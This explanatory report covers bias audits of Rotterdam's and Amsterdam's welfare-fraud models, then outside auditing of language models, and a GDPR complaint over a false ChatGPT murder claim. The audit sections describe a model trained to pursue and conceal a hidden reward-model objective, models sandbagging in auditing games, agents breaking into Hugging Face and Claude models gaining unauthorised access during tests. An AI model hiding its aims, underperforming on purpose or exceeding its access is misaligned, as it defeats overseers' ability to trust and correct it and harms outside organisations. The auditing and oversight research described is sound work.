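Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom that worked with WIRED, had sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries to obtain a system like this. Rotterdam was the most forthcoming. It released the source code, a list of variables and internal evaluations, and eventually the trained model. It withheld the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each variable instead, but the file with the charts turned out to contain the real records too, without names.

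According to Lighthouse Reports, the model used 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, language and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree used the answers to up to nine questions, such as whether the person was a woman, to produce a number. Each new tree was built to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, and the program combined all the numbers into a score between 0 and 1. A single tree is easy to follow, but being a woman might raise the score in one tree and lower it in another, depending on the other answers. Nobody could therefore look up the effect of gender in a list of weights.

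The journalists measured such effects in two ways. They first compared the scores of different groups in the training data. Parents' share of the riskiest tenth was about 1.7 times their share of the data. The journalists then changed one fact at a time. For parenthood, they made two copies of the data, marked everyone as a parent in one and as childless in the other, and scored both. In this test, parents with one child were over-represented by a factor of only 1.09. Most of the difference between parents and other people therefore came from facts that tend to go with having children, such as a past relationship.

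The effect of gender was larger in the second test than in the first. The women in the data scored about 0.01 higher than the men on average, but changing only gender produced a gap of almost 0.02. Other differences between the men and the women had partly offset the effect of gender in the first test. Women were 1.25 times as likely as otherwise identical men to be flagged as among the riskiest tenth.

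Language mattered more. Changing everyone's Dutch from good to poor in the data made them 2.22 times as likely to be flagged. When the journalists combined several characteristics, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

Public documents could have raised the suspicion of bias. Rotterdam's Court of Audit had already warned, from the variables alone, that fluency in Dutch could lead to discrimination. But measuring the effect required the model itself. The training data showed a different fault. Age counted for more than any other variable, and young people got the highest scores, yet the model had learned from only 52 people under 27. A representative sample of the same size would have included about 880.

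The internal papers also showed that the city's code contained a test for bias that its staff had never used, and that an evaluation had found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. Random checks in Rotterdam uncovered a breach of the rules, deliberate or not, in about 21% of cases. If "accurate" refers to the share of investigations that found a breach, the model would have found one in about 32% of cases, a modest gain.

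The tests had weaknesses. Changing one fact about a real person can produce an unlikely person, such as a man over 60 with a small child. Rotterdam also retrained its model every year, so the results strictly apply only to the last version. Most seriously, the city did not disclose which people in the data had broken the rules. The journalists could therefore show that the model gave women higher scores, but not whether it wrongly flagged them more often.

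### What it takes to count wrongful flags

Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people who have done nothing wrong, and a model flags 100 of them in A and 200 in B. The false positive rate, the share of innocent people who are flagged, is 10% in A and 20% in B, so an innocent person in B is twice as likely to be investigated.

To check whether a model discriminates, someone has to know which group each person belongs to. A city that removes nationality from its model to avoid discriminating still needs people's nationality for this check.

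Someone also has to know who hasn't broken the rules, which is harder because a fraud office learns the truth mainly about people it investigates, and it investigates mainly people who are flagged. Suppose another 200 people in group A and 400 in group B have broken the rules, and the model flags half of them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Blameless people flagged | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
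| Rule-breakers flagged | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Flags that are wrong | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

An office that investigates only flagged people can fill in only the last row. It finds that half of its flags are wrong in each group and may conclude that the model treats the groups equally. It can't see the difference in the first row, because it doesn't know which of the people it didn't investigate broke the rules.

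One remedy is to investigate people chosen at random, whatever their score. If the office picked 240 people from group A and 280 from group B, it would expect to find about 200 blameless people in each sample, with 20 of them flagged in A and 40 in B. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. But the office would have to investigate about 400 blameless people to learn this. The result would also depend on the investigators, who will record more breaches in group B if they search its members' homes more thoroughly.

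Even with complete data, the groups can't come out equal on every measure. The quantities in the table are linked:

false positive rate = share of rule-breakers flagged × rule-breakers per blameless person × wrong flags per correct flag

For group A this gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1, and for group B 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. Group B has twice as many rule-breakers per blameless person, so as long as the model makes mistakes, at least one of the other three quantities must differ between the groups. The office could raise the cut-off for group B until only 100 blameless people there were flagged. It would then miss more of that group's rule-breakers, and a flag would mean something different in each group, so someone has to decide which inequality matters most.

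Few outsiders get the data for such a comparison. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of real decisions at a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use are still rare.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to avoid the scandals that earlier Dutch systems had caused. The model would screen new welfare applications and pick out those that needed investigation, a job caseworkers were doing at the time. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found something, and less bias than its caseworkers showed.

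Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people can read. It learns from data, as Rotterdam's model did, but adds up a separate contribution from each fact, and sometimes from pairs of facts, so staff can see how much an applicant's assets, for instance, raised the score. Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, used 15 facts, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who might reject the flag.

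When the city tested the first version, investigators rechecked the flagged applications with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, although it used neither nationality nor ethnicity. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, in which how biased the model appears depends heavily on the measure chosen.

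| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model looks harsher on Dutch applicants in the second row and on non-Dutch applicants in the other three. The city chose the measure in the third row as its fairness test because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

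That choice was defensible, but a model could pass the test and still flag innocent applicants in one group more often than in the other. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants in this sample needed no investigation, compared with 40% of the others. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged 28% of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation (15 ÷ 53) and 37% of the non-Dutch ones (15 ÷ 40). The two measures would be closer among ordinary applicants, most of whom have nothing to investigate.

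To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap between the two nationality groups almost disappeared. But the correction made things worse for full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

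### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The bias reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at choosing them.

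The cut-off was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model greatly overestimated how often investigation was needed. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Some of the gap between men and women may have been due to chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women were wrongly flagged. Women would then have been wrongly flagged about 22% more often, but a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. The Municipality of Amsterdam describes the bias analysis as inconclusive. It also contradicts the journalists on accuracy, reporting that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with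 fewer false positives. The model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so neither side could compare the two on the same applications.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain that the model did not discriminate. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with an algorithm that showed "enormous bias". The council supported him in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

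Outsiders know so much about this failure because Amsterdam was unusually open. It gave the journalists its code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing records about applicants, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says this arrangement was the first of its kind, as far as the newsroom knows. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and staff couldn't exactly reproduce some of their own earlier results, but without this arrangement the error rates in the table would not have become public.

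### Does the failure show that a fair model is impossible?

*Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that people close to the project disagree about its lesson. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought more time wouldn't help. He had warned that a correction for nationality could leave migrant women worse off, that a correction for migrant women could leave those in certain neighbourhoods worse off, and so on. He also thought it wrong in principle to judge people by predictions based on others' behaviour.

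Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that by stopping it, the city chose to go back to caseworkers. The city's tests had found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

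One failed pilot can't show that every such model will be unfair. De Zwart's point about ever smaller groups is statistically correct, since 1,600 applications include too few migrant mothers from any one district to test for bias against them. But the same problem applies to caseworkers, whose decisions are harder to rerun than a program's. Berkers has the stronger argument here, because if the possibility of hidden bias rules out the model, it also counts against the caseworkers who replaced it.

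Random checks avoid much of the problem because everyone has the same chance of selection, which makes the false positive rate the same for every group. But they find fewer breaches. Based on rough figures from Rotterdam, 100 random investigations would uncover about 21 breaches, compared with about 32 for 100 investigations chosen by the model. A city that prefers the model has to argue that finding about 11 more breaches justifies unequal treatment.

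In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) thinks the debate focuses too much on differences between groups. He argues that even if COMPAS, the program used on Loomis, had shown no racial disparity, people could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they might commit, or to a score they can't challenge. The same holds for welfare. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025), which asked ten municipalities to publish their impact assessments and bias analyses, warns that an algorithm may judge people ineligible because of savings they no longer have. If old records affect every group equally, a bias test won't detect the mistake.

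### Did seeing the models help anyone control them?

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without knowing* that people too easily assume that seeing a system means understanding it and being able to govern it. They list ten limits of transparency. For example, disclosure achieves little if its recipients have no power to act on it, and it can quickly become outdated when a system keeps changing. They propose basing accountability on looking across a system, at the people and institutions that surround the code, rather than on needing to look inside it.

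The Rotterdam case supports much of this. The journalists saw more of the model than almost any outsider had seen of such a system, but the city had already paused it, prompted by auditors who had much less detail. The journalists found that only 70% of the variables were the same in the 2017–2018 and 2020–2021 models. Some of the most likely sources of bias lay outside the code, so reading all 500 trees would not have revealed them. Many people in the training data had been investigated because of anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

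Another limit is that official public information can be detailed but badly outdated. Amsterdam's Algorithm Register, which the city uses to inform the public, marks Smart Check as out of use in its *Researchworthiness* entry. Yet the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as better than staff and more equal in its treatment of almost all sensitive groups, and it doesn't give the pilot's results.

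Still, inspection did affect the outcome in Amsterdam, because the results reached the alderman, who had the authority to stop the project. The alderman needed only the error rates for that, not an understanding of the model. The outcome of the SyRI case also depended on authority, since the judges had the power to stop the system and did so without being able to see it at all.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes a related argument about interpretability, the quality Amsterdam sought when it chose a readable model. In *Against Interpretability*, as summarised by Pedeferri (2021), she objects that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. If there is a more direct way to reach that goal, insisting on interpretability only narrows the search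 for a solution.

The evidence from both cities supports her view on discrimination. Amsterdam's designers discovered their readable model's biases by counting wrongful flags, not by reading how it weighed the 15 facts. Rotterdam's model was far harder to read, but the journalists could measure the effect of gender by submitting altered records and comparing the scores. This requires only black-box access and realistic records to alter. Neither kind of model could provide the missing information about who had broken the rules.

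Her argument is weaker where people object to the facts a model uses. Amsterdam's welfare recipients objected that an early version counted their year of birth against them. To make that objection, they needed an understandable list of variables rather than error rates, and the readable design would have let them see what each variable did. A flagged applicant who wants to contest the suspicion also needs to know which fact raised it. Interpretability can help with that, though a well-kept file might help as much.

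### The recipients' request

Amsterdam presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, in late 2021. In March 2022, two months before a run of the initial model showed heavy bias, the council advised the city to stop. It thought that variables such as year of birth were discriminatory, and that using so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

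The second objection can be illustrated with 1,000 applications, of which 30 would be fraudulent. If a model flagged 20 of those and 10% of the 970 honest applicants, it would flag 97 honest people, nearly five for every fraudster it caught. Halving its false positive rate would still leave more than two. The city could answer that Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud, and that more than half of the city's existing investigations of applications found nothing wrong. Neither side needed to know the model's internals to make these arguments.

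The city responded by removing age and some other variables and taking more care with personal data. These were real improvements, but the council had asked the city to end the project, and the city treated that advice as a list of faults to fix. Elected city councillors had even less influence. They learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

A right to challenge the model's results might not have won the recipients over either. In a study of benefit recipients described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and left their basic opposition unchanged. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of Amsterdam's Participation Council, said its members had always considered the existing caseworker system discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the cost of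 living and its own distrust of people on welfare. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

The recipients eventually got the result they wanted, but Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check because the pilot could not rule out discrimination. If the error rates had been equal, the city would probably have continued, even though the objections about privacy and democratic control would have been just as strong. To meet the recipients' demand directly, the city would have had to decide whether it wanted such a model before spending years building one, and give recipients or their elected representatives a real say in that decision.

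Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, has since said that the city won't use AI to evaluate applicants again. The Participation Council can't hold the city to that because the council ceased to exist in 2024.

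## Outside investigators' access to language models

Amsterdam's alderman could stop Smart Check once city staff had counted its wrongful flags. Nobody can make a similar count for a language model that writes software and runs commands for hours at a time, because nobody can list in advance everything it might do. Most people who now want to inspect these models are evaluators, researchers and legislators. Many of them fear that a model may be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer did not intend.

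The developer can't find a large language model's aims by reading its code, because the model learns from text and from feedback about its replies.

### Good behaviour for more than one reason

Suppose a company trains a model to repair software and scores each repair with an automatic test. The model may learn to repair software, or it may learn to get high scores, which usually requires repairing the software. On ordinary jobs, nobody could tell which it had learned. The difference appears when a bug is very hard to fix and the test file is easy to change.

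An investigator might start with a 10% suspicion that she has the score-seeking model. If both models would pass every test she sets, a thousand passes leave her suspicion at 10%. But if the score-seeker would fail one test in a hundred, 300 passes in a row reduce it to about 0.5%:

0.1 × 0.99³⁰⁰ ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99³⁰⁰) ≈ 0.005

She therefore needs tests on which the two models would behave differently, and to design them she has to guess what the other aim might be. Even tests based on good guesses may fail if the model can tell a test from real work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, raised this problem in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results.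 It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR examined the agents' reasoning and messages and concluded in August that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers, which was the obvious explanation. Knowing the motive matters even when the behaviour is known, because securing the answers would do little to stop agents that want to learn how they are scored. However, Anthropic's experiment with hints in test questions had shown that written reasoning is imperfect evidence.

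### A model with a planted objective

A test of whether investigators can uncover a model's hidden aim works only if someone already knows what the aim is. Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, therefore built a model with an aim they chose and described the result in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025).

The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a chatbot's replies during training in place of human raters. The researchers generated documents about 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even in dishes where it doesn't belong. They trained a version of Claude on these documents, and then on examples of a chatbot exploiting 47 of the flaws. They also trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

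As a check, the model had seen no examples of a chatbot exploiting the other five flaws, though it had read about them. It exploited them anyway, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim, to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and not just 47 separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about the objective or the training. Three could read its weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not find it.

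The successful teams combined several kinds of evidence. They tried prompts that might get around the model's training to keep quiet. They searched the training data, which included documents about reward models, for anything that might explain the model's odd habits. They used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break down a model's internal values into thousands of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise. If a feature that responds to text about reward models is also active while the model writes a recipe, the investigator can search the training data for a connection.

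An investigator who could only prompt the model might notice the chocolate in its recipes but could explain it in many ways, such as a bad cookbook in the training data. The model also added lines to its poems about the poems themselves. The recipes and poems don't show that the two habits are connected, and the researchers had trained the model not to mention the connection.

One team's failure is little evidence about black-box access in general, since the teams may also have differed in skill. The three other teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. The task was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because Marks and colleagues had planted the objective through documents that described it. If a model picked up an aim by accident, its training data may not include any such documents.

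Later audits have had mixed results. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers had AI agents investigate the same model on their own. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of several parallel investigations raised this to 42%. If attempts were independent, five would include at least one correct answer about half the time (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50), but someone who didn't already know the objective would still have to recognise it among the wrong answers.

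Investigators can fail even with access to a model's internals. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a contest in which one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The other team could not reliably identify the underperforming models, even with tools that read internal values. Further training on a single correct example restored those models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an investigator who relied on this sign would wrongly flag some of them.

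*AuditBench* (2026) tested an AI investigator on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The investigator did best with tools that needed only black-box access and used other models to write varied prompts. Tools that read the models' internals helped less. This suggests that more access does not always produce better audits, at least while the tools for using it are immature.

### The case for more than prompts and replies

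*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for deeper access and distinguishes four main kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and replies | Run tests and look for prompts that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Search for failures more efficiently |
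| White-box | Weights, internal values, and the ability to train the model further | Search for failures directly, study what the model represents, and look for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the company's own test results | Trace a fault to its source and design better tests |

Their first argument is that a model can receive so many different inputs that nobody can try more than a tiny share of them. Black-box tests can show that a failure exists, but without further assumptions they can't show that none does. Developers who know the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

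Black-box access also hides how the parts of a system work together. If a separate filter blocks a model's dangerous replies, the auditor sees only safe ones. She can't tell whether the model itself is safe or what would happen if the filter failed.

White-box access lets an auditor find failures much faster by computing gradients, which show how much a small change in each part of the input would affect the output. For example, an auditor might look for a slight alteration that makes a model mislabel a 10,000-pixel picture it had labeled correctly. With the weights, the auditor can calculate the effect of every pixel in one pass. An outsider who changes one pixel at a time needs about 10,000 queries to learn roughly the same thing. The advantage is smaller with text, which can't be changed by tiny amounts, and Casper and colleagues accept that prompts written by people are among the most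 effective ways to make language models fail. But they point out that automated white-box searches find different failures, such as those caused by strings of gibberish that no person would think of typing.

Access to a model's internals might also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. She can compare its answers to conservative and liberal users, but even if a few hundred pairs match, the chatbot might still flatter users on a subject she didn't test. If the model's internal activations didn't differ between the two groups, it would have no basis for treating them differently. In practice, she can only show that her tools found no difference, which is weaker evidence.

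Developers often suppress a harmful ability without removing it. An auditor who can train the model a little more may find out whether the ability is still there.

Outside-the-box access covers material other than the network itself, such as training data and documents. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. Documents can show why developers made a choice and how they responded to their own test results, the kind of record that mattered most in Robodebt.

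*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more emphasis on the strengths of black-box access, which works the same way for any kind of model, shows how the system actually behaves, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. But it treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so the two papers are largely compatible.

### Security and secrecy

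Companies have two main reasons to refuse deeper access. Someone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and competitors could profit from details of how a company trains its models. Google told the EU in 2021, when lawmakers were drafting the AI Act, that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

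Casper and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk of leaks. An auditor could send her analyses to the company's servers, which would run them on the real model and return only the results. She could develop them on a mock version first. She could instead work at the company's offices, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. Contracts and laws could also punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors. They add that employees may be a greater danger to trade secrets than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

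None of this removes the risk, because some results would allow a clever auditor to reconstruct weights she has never seen. The company therefore needs a way to object to particular requests, and somebody has to settle the dispute. When they wrote, nobody had worked out how to make a remote system secure but still flexible enough for serious research.

These measures also protect only what the auditor sees. They don't settle how much she may tell others, which has become the main dispute about secrecy in METR's work with Anthropic.

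### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument for that rating. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It considers severe misalignment across a model's behaviour very unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because of its alignment tests. It expects its safeguards to limit the harm from narrower problems. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

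In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They relied only on the internal version of the report and did no investigation inside the company. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but the reviewers say the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

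Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version made Jurkovic and colleagues think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

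The two conclusions are consistent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous aim and a 1 in 1,000 chance that such a model could carry it out. The risk is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. If a more capable successor is just as likely to have such an aim but has a 1 in 10 chance of carrying it out, the risk rises to 1 in 100. Reassurance based on a model's weakness therefore has to be re-established for each stronger model, and eventually it won't be possible.

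Another common reassurance is that nothing has gone badly wrong so far. In its March review, METR said it would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That is reasonable evidence, but its value depends on how hard people have looked for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it discovered that the scan had missed some, and it then found the fourth case, which involved an early version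 of Opus 4.6 in January 2026.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The outsiders' request was useful before they had read anything, because it led the company to check its own records.

METR's access varied greatly across three of its evaluations from autumn 2026. The first was a short test of a new model, which METR (2026) described in September. The last, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research.

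| Evaluation | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | The model and its visible reasoning for 10 business days, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | It could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| Misalignment risk, October | The internal risk report | It could veto or redact, but redacted nothing |
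| Speed of AI research, November | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | It could redact non-public information, and METR could say that it had |

In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

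Readers of these reviews have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thinks they should have to do this as little as possible. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. Cotra therefore thinks investigators should produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other companies can copy methods that work, independent scientists can draw their own conclusions, and everyone can see which evaluators are good.

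Anthropic says some of the evidence could help malicious users or competitors. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep access for evaluators as a substitute for publishing everything. The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold some details. The commercial concern is harder to assess from outside, because the same redaction can protect a trade secret and spare the company embarrassment. A partial remedy is to let a second evaluator, chosen by someone else, read the redacted passages and report whether the published conclusions follow from them.

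### What reading the network can add

White-box access is only as useful as the tools for interpreting what it reveals, so progress in interpretability affects what auditors should ask for. Anthropic has one of the largest interpretability teams. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that the team would shift from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months.

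Researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. They have had more success translating its internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic is starting to base monitors for its production models on such translations. Its research page describes training Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, and says such methods make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning.

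So an investigator can't yet expect to read a list of a model's aims from its weights, but she can get leads. If the translated activity mentions a grader while the model repairs software, she has reason to suspect score-seeking and can test for it, for example with a job in which the honest repair would score badly. Marks and colleagues confirmed their planted aim in a similar way, by checking that the model exploited flaws it had never practised on. The translation alone would not be enough, because a fluent sentence may misdescribe the activity it translates, and there is no original text to compare it with.

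Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard, but the tools can still help as one safeguard among several. For example, limits on what a model can reach might stop 99 of every 100 harmful attempts, and a monitor might catch 7 in 10 of the rest. If the two fail independently, 3 attempts in 1,000 would get through, compared with 300 with the monitor alone. An outside auditor could check such figures with planted cases, as Uber could with its reviewers, without needing to understand how the monitor works.

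### Who wants investigators inside the companies

Outside evaluation of the most advanced models has so far depended mainly on their developers' cooperation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess the risks from AI agents they used internally. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

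A month later, six METR employees started work at Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their findings. According to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026), Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with banking because a bank can't send its supervisor away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These ties don't show that its conclusions are wrong, and its October review was unflattering. But they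 would be a problem under the rules for financial auditors, and the objection about authority would apply even to an evaluator with no such ties. METR can tell the public what it finds, but it can't order Anthropic to act on it.

The White House has also asked for outside auditors, but on looser terms. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They have also committed to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by then. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

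The order of these deadlines is a weakness, because the companies will choose their auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. The standards are also the companies' own. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its written rules needs documents, logs and interviews, but may not need access to the weights. She could confirm that the company ran every test it promised without learning whether a model had recognised that it was being tested.

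The draft SAFE AI Act, proposed by members of Congress, is closer to bank supervision. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) by the news site Transformer. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, so an evaluator's findings could lead to restrictions the company did not choose. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. Government evaluators would have more authority than METR, but they would need the same scarce expertise and would answer to an administration with its own interests.

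Even an evaluator with legal powers depends on employees who know which questions to ask, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how easily that help can be lost. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. Korbak said the company had objected to the way communication with METR was handled, and that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

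Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company needs rules about confidential information, and a researcher may break them with good intentions. But if employees don't know what they may tell an evaluator, the cautious ones will say little. An access agreement could list the subjects staff may discuss without permission and bar the company from punishing them for doing so. The EU's Platform Work Directive similarly protects employees who overrule an automated system.

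## Removing a false statement from a language model

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. He has never faced a criminal charge, though he does have three sons and his home town is Trondheim, as ChatGPT said. He wanted OpenAI to correct the answer.

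### What Holmen asked for

noyb, the group that compared Austrian credit scores, took his case to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. In its complaint, noyb (2025) asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and to "fine-tune" its model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, so that it gives accurate results about him. It also asks for a temporary limit on the use of his data and suggests a fine. Unlike CK, the Austrian phone customer, Holmen did not ask how the system had reached its result.

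The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and companies to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The GDPR also gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected (Article 16) and, in certain cases, to have their data erased (Article 17). noyb did not invoke these rights for Holmen, though he wants what amounts to both correction and erasure.

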